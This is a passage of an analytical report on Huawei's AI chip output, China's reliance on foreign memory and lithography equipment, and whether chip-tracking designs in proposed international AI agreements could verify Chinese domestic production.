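In September 2025, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, along with 100,000 of a new chip with four dies. Together these would need 1.6 million dies, which matches the total the sources gave. Huawei has since changed its plans. The 950 has two smaller dies and the 950PR has become the main product, so the old plan can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips, which contain about 3 million dies.

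The same sources gave a much lower figure for 2025, saying Huawei would make roughly 300,000 910Cs and use up to 1 million dies, including some from stock. Patel and colleagues estimated 653,000 910Cs, and their total for all Ascends implies almost 1.5 million dies. Bloomberg's sources were describing a plan partway through the year and said output had improved over the summer, so Huawei may have exceeded that plan. If it didn't, more of the stockpiled HBM would have been left for 2026.

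Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree on 2025, but this only weakly confirms either figure because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for several inputs. A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends better supports Epoch AI's 2026 estimate.

Revenue is another rough check. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, or $8,000 a chip for 1.5 million chips. That seems low next to the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. The 950PR is presumably cheaper, and chips Huawei keeps for its own cloud service may not count as sales. But $12 billion would also fit fewer, more expensive chips.

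### How does this compare with Nvidia?

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. The average Nvidia chip is also nearly seven times as powerful, at 3.9 H100e compared with 0.6. Nvidia's total would therefore be 23 million H100e, about 26 times Huawei's 880,000. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei would reach only 6% of Nvidia's output.

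Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing production. At that share, China's total for 2026 would be roughly 1.1 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's. China's other AI chip designers compete with Huawei for the same memory. Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

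If Huawei could use neither foreign HBM nor slower memory, it could make only the 240,000 950DTs, and Nvidia's output would have nearly 200 times as much computing power. Epoch AI attributes this gap to Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM and chips with 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte.

Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to a factor of 11 by 2028 as CXMT and XMC expand. But Nvidia's newer chips will have about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much total computing power. Huawei would make around 1 million H100e from domestic HBM that year. Its output would be 1% of Nvidia's in computing power but 3.2% in memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model is generating text.

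Smuggled HBM could raise the total, but closing the gap with Nvidia would take an enormous amount. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and Huawei would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

More memory would also increase demand for SMIC's wafers. Huawei could respond to scarce HBM by using more logic dies per gigabyte of memory, as Nvidia does, but each extra die takes up wafer space. Production could then depend on SMIC's capacity and yields.

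Epoch AI's most optimistic calculation for China assumes that by the end of 2030, Chinese firms will start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei might then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

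## Which foreign machines and materials does Chinese production still need?

Chinese companies can design AI chips and make their logic dies in China, but their fabs still depend on foreign machines, parts and materials. Lithography machines are among the hardest to replace. The state-owned Chinese company Aishengna reportedly delivered its first five machines in 2026, but they still need testing and are well behind ASML's.

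### Three kinds of independence

When officials or companies call China self-sufficient in AI chips, they can mean that it no longer needs foreign chips, foreign foundries or foreign equipment.

China no longer depends entirely on foreign chip sellers. Huawei, Cambricon and others sell Chinese-designed AI chips, and a data centre can run on them alone. But leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia hardware, and Huawei can't make enough Ascends to replace it.

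China is closer to independence from foreign foundries than from foreign memory. SMIC makes most of the logic dies for the Ascend 950, and Huali is preparing to become a second source of 7 nm-class wafers, but Huawei still uses foreign HBM. If SemiAnalysis is right that TSMC also made switches for Huawei's large systems, those systems depend on a foreign foundry too.

China still depends on foreign makers of machines, spare parts, materials and design software. If these supplies were cut off, a fab could keep using the lithography machines it already has, but it would have to stop when it ran out of chemicals.

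### What a DUV fab has to buy

| Input | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese substitutes | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | Aishengna and SMEE, at an early stage | Bans on newer models; some fabs can buy the NXT:1980 series |
| Etch and deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC and SiCarrier, with growing sales | Limits on advanced machines |
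| Metrology (measurement and inspection) | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech | Skyverse and others, with a small share | Limits on advanced machines |
| Photoresist for 193 nm light | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Under 1% of the market | Imports continue, but Japan could restrict them |
| Servicing and spare parts | The machines' makers | Fabs' own engineers and second-hand parts | Some limits; a US bill would add more |
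| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Empyrean and Huawei's own tools | US ban on sales to Huawei |

SMIC's advanced processes depend on immersion machines, which are DUV machines that project light through water. ASML has 98.7% of that market, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The Netherlands began restricting some of these machines in 2023, but Chinese fabs can still get the NXT:1980Di, a 2015 model good enough for 7 nm-class chips. AI Futures Project also writes that export controls cut SMIC off from new immersion machines, while Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certain SMIC sites could still receive the NXT:1980. Both claims could be true of different sites, since the restrictions depend partly on whether a fab makes advanced chips.

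SMIC relies on multipatterning, so it needs more etch and deposition machines than a fab with EUV would. Chinese toolmakers are strongest in this area. AI Futures Project notes that sales of Chinese etch, deposition and cleaning machines have grown quickly as fabs responded to export controls. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese companies now outsell KLA in etch and deposition. However, KLA is mainly a metrology company, so a comparison with Applied Materials or Lam Research would be a harder test. Teardowns can't show whose machines SMIC uses for etching, because the etching leaves no sign of the toolmaker on a finished die.

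Metrology machines check how well patterns line up and where defects occur. Fabs need them to improve yields, especially on a process such as N+3.

Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist, or light-sensitive coating, used with immersion machines, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Most of the rest comes from Japan. A fab can store a spare lithography machine for years, but photoresist deteriorates, so a stockpile protects it only for a short time.

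Lithography machines also need regular recalibration and new parts. Without help from the machines' makers, fabs would probably have more breakdowns and poorer alignment before any machine failed completely. Design software is less vulnerable to a sudden cut-off, because an installed program keeps working without its vendor. Huawei said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for 14 nm and older processes. It has since designed several chips for more advanced processes, but has not said whose software it used.

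### How fabs stayed supplied

Chinese companies often bought equipment before new controls took effect because they expected the controls. CXMT, for example, expected to be added to the US Entity List in 2024 and stockpiled years' worth of machines, according to Patel and colleagues. It was still not on the list in September 2025.

Chinese chipmakers had more time to buy equipment because export rules differed between countries. The United States routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules because their governments have rules of their own. Patel and colleagues found that those governments often matched a new US rule about six months late, or never. In the meantime, Japanese toolmakers could accept rush orders that American companies had to refuse. Many important suppliers came to earn well over 40% of their revenue in China.

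The Netherlands and Japan also lacked matching rules on re-exports, so restricted machines could reach China through another country. Swiss companies such as VAT Group, which makes vacuum components, can also sell parts to Chinese toolmakers without comparable controls.

Machines can also move from permitted buyers to restricted ones inside China. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of fabs and shell companies linked to Huawei, only some of which are under export controls. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also refer to the "possible diversion" of more than $30 billion of imported equipment, about four times Huawei's 2024 spending. The figure is best read as a suspicion because they don't say which machines moved or where.

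The MATCH Act, a US bill introduced in April 2026, is meant to close gaps between countries' export controls. It would give allies 150 days to match US limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. The bill would also cover more DUV machines and tighten the rules on servicing machines already in China. The Dutch foreign ministry objects that each country should set its own export rules.

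ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. There is some evidence for this. AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese chip executive who said in 2023 that no manufacturer had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its fab. Toolmakers improve their machines by working with fabs that run them every day, and a fab that can still buy from ASML has little reason to help a domestic toolmaker do this. But the Chinese government is already paying for the development of domestic machines and can press fabs to take part. A ban would reduce SMIC's supply immediately, while a good substitute would still take years to develop.

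### Chinese DUV machines

SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment), founded in 2002, was long China's leading lithography company, but it sold very few of its 90 nm machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a newer company, Yuliangsheng, helped develop the country's first advanced DUV machine, which SMIC and Huawei are testing on their production lines. Yuliangsheng grew out of SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Patel and colleagues say Huawei created to copy foreign machines. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, but the Financial Times found that Huawei was investing in lithography suppliers and helping to get their machines into Chinese fabs.

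Aishengna now leads production of Chinese immersion lithography machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that the company has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that fabs were beginning to test them.

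Optics labelled "28 nm" may still contribute to a finer chip. As the NXT:1980Di shows, an immersion machine can make 7 nm-class chips if its overlay, the alignment of successive patterns, is precise enough. It must also work quickly and without frequent breakdowns. JP Morgan's analysts wrote that the important measures are "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Nobody has published results on these measures for Aishengna's machines.

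SMEE showed new machines in November 2026 and said that more than 90% of the key components in its front-end systems, which print circuits on wafers, were Chinese. It also said these systems were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Even if the 90% figure is accurate, the remaining parts could be the hardest to make. Yuliangsheng's machine, for instance, uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses came from old ASML machines, each Chinese machine built this way used up a foreign one.

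### Chinese EUV machines

Chinese engineers have also built a prototype EUV machine, as Reuters reported in December 2025. It contains parts from older ASML machines and parts bought second-hand through intermediaries, according to AI Futures Project. About 100 recent graduates are reverse-engineering components. People in the project said they could hardly have built the prototype without former ASML employees. The prototype had produced no chips by August 2026. The official target for the first chips is 2028, but James says 2030 is more realistic.

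Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Also in October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a separate EUV light source, with an output of 15 watts according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Chipmakers long regarded about 250 watts as the minimum for volume production. Exposure time is roughly inversely proportional to power, so each exposure would take about 17 times as long at 15 watts as at 250.

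Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. A light source is only one part of an EUV machine, which also needs extremely precise mirrors and wafer stages.

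### When could Chinese machines replace ASML's?

Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, which would keep SMIC at 5 nm-class density or below until then. AI Futures Project expects a longer wait, based on how long ASML took.

The DUV estimate compares Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML introduced the NXT:1980Di eight years later, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years after that. Adding 8 and 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second calculation, based on when each industry began developing the technology, gives 2032 to 2038. For EUV, the same two methods give 2037 to 2039 and 2038 to 2044.

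Aishengna's first deliveries fit this timetable. ASML shipped its first NXT machine in 2009, two years after the models that resemble Yuliangsheng's prototype. At the same pace, a Chinese equivalent would arrive around 2027.

These dates are based on one company's history, and China could move faster. Its engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked and can skip the failures, such as the attempt to make EUV light from xenon. Former ASML staff, stolen trade secrets and better AI tools could also save time. But Chinese suppliers have much less experience than companies such as Zeiss, and a delay in one component can hold up the whole machine.

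Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic. In March 2026, he predicted fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The EUV prediction is compatible with volume production in the late 2030s, because ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. The DUV predictions conflict, unless Patel meant machines that can't yet make 7 nm-class chips.

Epoch AI's judgement therefore looks sound for EUV and probably for SMIC's most demanding DUV layers. Simpler Chinese machines could still increase the supply of AI chips before 2030. SMIC could use them for layers with coarser patterns and keep its ASML machines for the finest patterns. A fab that makes 28 nm chips could also switch to Chinese machines and pass its ASML machines to an advanced fab.

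### Estimating capacity from machine sales

ASML's sales records cover nearly every immersion machine in China, so an outsider with those records could calculate an upper limit on chip production. A machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour around the clock would make about 145,000 exposures a month. If each advanced wafer needs 50 exposures, one machine could support about 2,900 advanced wafers a month.

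The resulting limit is far above actual production. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. If all of them were immersion machines and made only advanced chips, they could support about 520,000 wafers a month. At that rate, about 7 machines could make the fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers that Nikkei estimates, and about 16 could make the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates for SMIC. We can't tell from total sales which estimate is closer, because most of the machines make memory and older types of chip.

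The same arithmetic casts doubt on AI Futures Project's claim that China can expand 7 nm production only with domestic machines or further imports. Moving existing lithography machines of the right type to advanced fabs would provide enough lithography capacity for a large expansion, although those fabs would also need enough etch, deposition and metrology equipment.

An outsider therefore needs to know where each machine is. ASML knows where it installed its machines, and its service engineers would probably notice if one had moved. A ban on servicing would make Chinese production harder, but it would also end the engineers' visits.

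Sales records become less useful for estimating chip output as machines age. Output from the same machines can rise as a fab improves its yield, or fall as parts wear out, without any new sale. A fall in China's share of sales is also hard to interpret. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 but about 16% of its sales in the first half of 2026. Chinese fabs may have slowed their expansion or begun installing stockpiled machines, or ASML may have sold more elsewhere.

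Chinese-made machines don't appear in foreign sales records. The 25 machines that Aishengna planned for 2026 and 2027 would equal about 14% of the number of DUV machines China imported from 2021 to 2024. The company has no website and discloses nothing about its operations.

Photoresist sales could remain informative for longer. Fabs can't store resist for long and use more of it when they expose more wafers, so imports would show roughly how much they are printing. Import records wouldn't separate AI chips from phone chips or memory, and they would lose their value once fabs could buy good resist from Chinese suppliers.

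## What does supply-chain tracking assume, and do the two cases break it?

Most published designs for verifying an AI agreement depend on only a few companies being able to make AI chips. The TSMC diversion shows that a maker's records can name the wrong customer, but a treaty could largely fix that by tracking the dies after the sale. Chinese production is harder to deal with because foreign companies have no record of the finished chips and inspectors would have to rely on records from China.

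### What the designs say about chipmakers

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of who owns each AI chip. An international consortium would monitor production at every advanced fab, for example by filming key machines. It would also supervise the transport of wafers and dies to the packagers, and if any went missing, the last company to hold them would be responsible. The directory would link each finished chip's ID to its owner and record any later sale. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen fabs that could make chips at 14 nm or below, and assumed that countries could detect new ones by monitoring the supply of lithography equipment.

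Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centres. A country could split a large training run between many sites of about 5,000 chips, each small enough to hide. Most data centres also have no AI chips, so inspectors would waste many visits. By contrast, fewer than 20 fabs make the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking critical equipment, such as EUV machines, could prevent covert chip production for years, unless another way of making the chips became viable.

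The most detailed rules are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Inspectors would monitor the production of logic dies and HBM, then testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A council, initially the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. To find existing chips, governments would use sales records from server makers and chip companies, including Huawei. Scher and colleagues think even classified state projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

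Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and judged that chip tracking, backed by controls on fabs and transfers, is technically sufficient today. They rely on the industry's bottlenecks: TSMC's packaging and logic dies, the three makers of HBM, and ASML's EUV machines. They consider a secret fab for frontier chips infeasible at present.

Six of the eight proposals would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections and only two include measures to detect illegal chip trading. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes both production tracking and fab inspections. It also makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions to keep its conclusions robust, according to a summary of the same name on the website of IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the work. *Verifying International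 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction.

These designs make up to four assumptions about chipmaking:

1. Few enough companies make AI chips for inspectors to cover them all.
2. The customer named on an order is the one that gets the chips.
3. Nobody can make AI chips in large numbers without EUV machines.
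4. Chipmakers will open their plants and records to inspectors.

### A wrong record and a missing record

When a chip is diverted, its maker has a record of it, but the record lists the wrong owner. TSMC knew which customer had ordered the dies, but apparently not that they would end up with Huawei. For chips produced domestically, no foreign company has a record. SMIC and Huawei presumably keep records, but outsiders can't see them.

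Inspectors can check who holds the chips by asking to see them. Suppose a treaty had required Sophgo to show its dies on request. If all of them had gone to Huawei, asking to see any one die would have exposed this. If Sophgo had passed on only 1%, inspectors would have needed to ask for about 300 randomly chosen dies to have a 95% chance of picking a missing one (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Each die would also need an ID that is hard to copy, to keep Sophgo from showing the same die twice.

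Sampling from a list of declared chips can't find chips that were left off the list. If SMIC made 100,000 dies and declared 90,000, inspectors could check every declared die and find nothing wrong. To detect the missing 10,000, they would need a separate measure of SMIC's output, such as the number of wafers entering the fab.

Investigators can also correct the record of a diversion years later. If China declared its 910Bs and 910Cs under a treaty, inspectors could open a sample, estimate how many dies came from TSMC and compare the result with TSMC's total. Nobody outside China could provide such a total for the Ascend 950, because its logic dies come mainly from SMIC. The diverted dies may therefore be easier to account for than those Huawei bought legally at home.

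Some safeguards don't depend on sales records. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the use of national intelligence agencies. One of their interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said many people at a chipmaker would know if someone changed the design of an existing chip, because changes need several approvals and leave a paper trail. Staff knowledge like this is useful when cheating requires the chipmaker's staff to break their own procedures. It would have helped less with Sophgo's order, because TSMC's staff could follow every procedure without learning where the dies were going. The people with something to report were probably at the companies that bought the dies and passed them on.

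### How much computing power did the diversion supply?

The diverted dies could have supplied at most about 860,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), if Huawei had enough memory for them:

1. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC made 2.9 million dies. At two dies per chip, they would be enough to assemble 1.45 million 910Cs.
2. If 75% worked after packaging, as CSIS's sources said, Huawei would have about 1.09 million working chips.
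3. Epoch AI counts 430,000 910Cs as 340,000 H100e, or 0.79 each, so these chips would provide about 860,000 H100e.

The true figure is probably lower. Assembling 1.45 million 910Cs would take 11.6 million stacks of HBM, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei received only 10.4 million before the US controls took effect. Without smuggled memory, the ceiling drops to about 770,000 H100e, and chips with SMIC-made dies also needed some of those stacks. CSIS's minimum of 2 million dies would give about 590,000 H100e.

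Even so, the diversion was large for Huawei. The ceiling of 860,000 H100e is close to the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's chips in 2026, some of which may contain the same TSMC dies. It is also near the top of Scher and colleagues' estimate that ordinary smuggling had brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China by 2025. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia produces 860,000 H100e in about two weeks.

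The limits in proposed agreements are much smaller than any of these amounts. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, any group of connected or co-located chips totaling more than 16 H100e must be in a declared and monitored facility. They chose that number partly because 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's threshold for banning a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten also list limits from *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. Both set their limits in operations per second, which the table converts to H100e using the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

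| Proposal | What happens above the limit | Limit in H100e | 910Cs needed to exceed it | Diversion ceiling as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 16 | 21 | 54,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence required | about 100 | about 130 | 8,500 |
| Aguirre | Licence required | about 1,000 | about 1,300 | 850 |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | about 10,000 | about 13,000 | 85 |
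| Aguirre | Ban | about 100,000 | about 130,000 | 8.5 |

Even under the loosest limit, the diverted dies would have been enough for eight banned clusters. Under the strictest, the dies from one TSMC wafer would have been enough to require monitoring. A wafer with about 58 good dies would make 29 packages, of which about 22 would work, with a combined 17 H100e. Scher and colleagues also set a memory limit of 1,280 GB, which is even easier to exceed, since eleven 910Cs have 1,408 GB.

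The diversion also affects estimates of how much computing power a country could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten subtract the chips that researchers can trace to an owner from the number produced worldwide. They conclude that about a million chips are unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster. The diverted dies alone would have been enough to make about a million 910Cs. The method also needs an accurate production total, because a chip missing from that total won't be counted as untraced.

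### Are there still only a few makers?

Very few companies make the best AI chips, but Huawei can now avoid most of the bottlenecks that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on. It has other packagers, and SMIC makes most of the 950's logic dies without EUV machines. Memory is still the tightest bottleneck, because no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume by late November.

Inspection would still be possible, because the list of companies to inspect would be short even with SMIC, Huali, CXMT, XMC and the Chinese packagers added. Making sure the list is complete would be harder, since the ownership of some Huawei-linked fabs is unclear.

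Koopmanschap and Barten's argument also concerns frontier chips, while the limits in the table apply to any AI chip. TSMC's dominance is good evidence that nobody can secretly make hundreds of thousands of chips as good as Nvidia's, but weak evidence that nobody could secretly make a few thousand as good as the 910C. Just 21 of those would exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

Memory has also become a less reliable way to recognise an AI chip. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The Ascend 950PR, which accounts for half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026, probably has no HBM. Inspectors would miss it if they counted only HBM stacks, but they could still recognise it by its logic die. The draft's memory limit covers any memory attached to an AI chip,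 so the 950PR's memory would count towards it.

### Is tracking EUV machines enough?

Tracking EUV machines can't prevent AI chip production, because SMIC was shipping 7 nm-class chips without them by 2022. Scher and Thiergart wrote that their forecast depended on no alternative production method becoming viable, but multipatterning with DUV machines was already viable when they published in November 2024.

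Scher and Thiergart also warn against assuming that a government can't use a method just because companies avoid it to save money. SMIC, for example, uses multipatterning despite the cost. A government that wanted to break an agreement could accept even higher costs, and Scher and Thiergart assume it might spend billions of dollars to do so.

EUV tracking would still limit the quality of Chinese chips, so China would need more of them for the same computing power. That would make a violation more expensive and easier to notice, but not impossible.

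Other rules in these designs cover DUV. Shavit counts every fab at 14 nm or below, which includes SMIC's advanced lines, and refers to lithography equipment in general. The draft treaty covers lithography, etching, deposition, measurement and packaging machines if they are used to make AI chips. Both sets of rules therefore cover SMIC, even though Scher and colleagues' commentary emphasises EUV.

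Including DUV makes the inspectors' job much larger, because most of China's DUV machines make ordinary chips. A single immersion machine could handle the lithography for about 2,900 advanced wafers a month, enough for 58,000 Ascend 950s, or about 29,000 H100e.

But a secret fab would need much more than lithography machines, including trained staff and memory for the finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that nobody could hide an entire advanced fab today. A known fab could more easily hide some of its AI chip production, since SMIC makes phone and AI chips on the same processes.

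### What would a treaty change?

These designs assume that China has signed an agreement. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, China would be a founding member with a veto over major decisions. SMIC would have to admit inspectors or stop making AI chips. Huawei would have to declare its existing stock, and both countries would have 120 days to move larger groups of chips into monitored facilities.

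Neither case broke such an agreement, because none existed. Sophgo's order may have led to a breach of US export rules, but no international body had the right to ask where the dies went. SMIC's work for Huawei is public and legal in China. The two cases therefore show how existing commercial records and export controls fail, but they are weaker evidence about a treaty that would add inspectors and a duty to declare chips.

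This is a good defence against diversion. Tracking Sophgo's dies to the packager and the final owner under a treaty would probably have exposed the scheme early. But inspectors would have to check more than TSMC's sales records. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could check limited samples of sales data. In this case, a sample could have shown a real order from an established company, with nothing obviously wrong. Inspectors would also have to cover the packagers, which Shavit notes are less concentrated than the fabs.

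The defence is weaker for Chinese production. SMIC is a large public company, and inspectors would know where to find its main plants. They could monitor new production there if China let them in, but they would have few independent records to check what they saw against. Someone who wanted to hide Nvidia chips would have to deceive companies in several countries or persuade them to lie. For an Ascend with Chinese memory, the designer, foundry, memory maker, packager and data centre could all be in China, and a government that wanted to cheat could tell them all to report the same false number.

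Koopmanschap and Barten say they didn't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement of the rules. For Chinese chips, checking is the hardest part of the problem. A treaty can require SMIC to declare its output, but inspectors still need a way to verify the declaration.

The same lack of trust affects the checks on how countries use their chips. Shavit's design relies on software inside each chip to log its activity. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector may not trust the companies that designed and made the chip, especially if the United States and China are checking each other. An American inspector would have to trust security features that Huawei designed and SMIC manufactured, and a Chinese inspector would have the same problem with Nvidia and TSMC. Baker and colleagues also describe separate devices that measure a chip's power use or network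 traffic without depending on the chip's maker, but inspectors can attach these only to chips they have found.

China's small output is a weak argument for leaving its chips out of tracking. Huawei's expected 2026 production, measured in computing power, is less than 4% of Nvidia's but 55,000 times the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Scher and colleagues reject the same kind of argument about existing chips because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total.

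Supply-chain tracking is weakest for chips that already exist. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will have made about 2.3 million Ascends in 2025 and 2026. If China declared 99% of them, the undeclared 23,000 would provide about 14,000 H100e (at the 2026 average of 0.6 H100e per chip), more than 800 times the draft's limit. Foreign estimates of Huawei's production are far too uncertain to reveal a gap of 1%. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips made before an agreement would be a challenge, though they think inspectors could locate many of them.

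China might also refuse the terms. The draft would restrict research into better chip manufacturing, which could stop SMIC from catching up with TSMC. It would also require the council's unanimous approval for any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even within one country, so the United States could block Aishengna from selling SMIC a lithography machine for an AI chip line. The United States would give up a lot too, including its lead in AI development, but China would have to accept a lasting disadvantage in an industry it has spent years trying to build.

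Domestic production also matters if a country leaves the agreement. A country that depended on TSMC could lose its supply of new chips almost at once. China could keep making Ascends, at about 73,000 H100e a month if production stayed at its expected 2026 level. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds up its chip industry and then withdraws. Their limits on equipment transfers and annual production could slow that build-up, but China would keep the fabs it already has.

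## How could inspectors count the output of a domestic chip factory?

Outsiders would probably notice a new advanced fab before it had made many chips. Counting a known fab's output is harder, because misjudging its yield by a few percentage points can hide thousands of AI chips a month. Inspectors could eliminate most of that error, but only by accounting for every die on every wafer, including the faulty ones.

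### Could a country hide a whole fab?

An advanced fab is hard to disguise. It needs a very large cleanroom, its own water-purification plant and regular deliveries of gases and chemicals, and it runs day and night. At roughly 1,500 kWh per wafer, a fab that starts 5,000 wafers a month draws about 10 MW. Many ordinary factories use as much electricity, so power use alone wouldn't identify a fab, but few have all these features.

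A secret fab would also need skilled staff. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggest checking that they aren't working on secret projects. Their estimate looks low for China, where SMIC alone has nearly 20,000 employees, but far fewer engineers have run a 7 nm-class process. If a few hundred of them left SMIC for an unnamed employer, their colleagues would notice.

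Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret fabs for frontier AI chips to remain infeasible for some years, but they are less confident about agreements that try to control small clusters. A pilot line processing only 100 wafers a month, with about 20 finished Ascend 950s per wafer, would make about 2,000 chips a month, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Such a line would still need at least one of each kind of machine and months of trial runs, so they expect even a small secret fab to be easier to find than the data centre that uses its chips.

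### The Huawei-linked fabs

Huawei's alleged fab network partly tests that view. In 2023, the US chip industry's trade association warned that Huawei was secretly building up fabs under other companies' names. *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* (Tom's Hardware) reported five fabs. By July 2026, the alleged network had grown to at least 11, according to *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (Amir, 2026). Huawei denies that the network exists.

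In 2025, the Financial Times investigated three of the plants, in Shenzhen's Guanlan district. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* says the newspaper relied on insiders, visits to the area and satellite images. The images show construction since 2022, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. Huawei runs one plant, which is meant to make 7 nm phone processors and Ascend dies. The toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure run the other two. Huawei denies links to both, but industry experts quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi* say it supports them with money, staff and technology.

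These cases support Koopmanschap and Barten on the narrow question of whether outsiders can find a fab. But nobody had tried very hard to hide the buildings, and their ownership and purpose remained in dispute. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes a start-up, Pengjin, that was not on the US Entity List and was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced logic chip maker that was on the list. Satellite photos can't show whether the two buildings share machines.

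Ownership would matter less under an AI agreement than it does for export controls. If the agreement covered every plant that could make AI chips or their memory, an inspector wouldn't need to know whether SwaySure belongs to Huawei. The list of covered plants would have to extend well beyond Shenzhen. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reports that a Huawei task force has supported SiEn, a chipmaker in Qingdao that was testing 14 nm production and hoped to reach 7 nm.

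Outsiders can locate fabs much more reliably than they can estimate their output. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues thought TSMC's output for Huawei was small compared with SMIC's production of 910B dies. Eleven months later, their firm, SemiAnalysis, put TSMC's contribution at more than 2.9 million dies and said Huawei's production would have been much lower without them. Specialists can badly misjudge where dies came from, so inspectors need to count them inside the fab.

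### A material balance for dies

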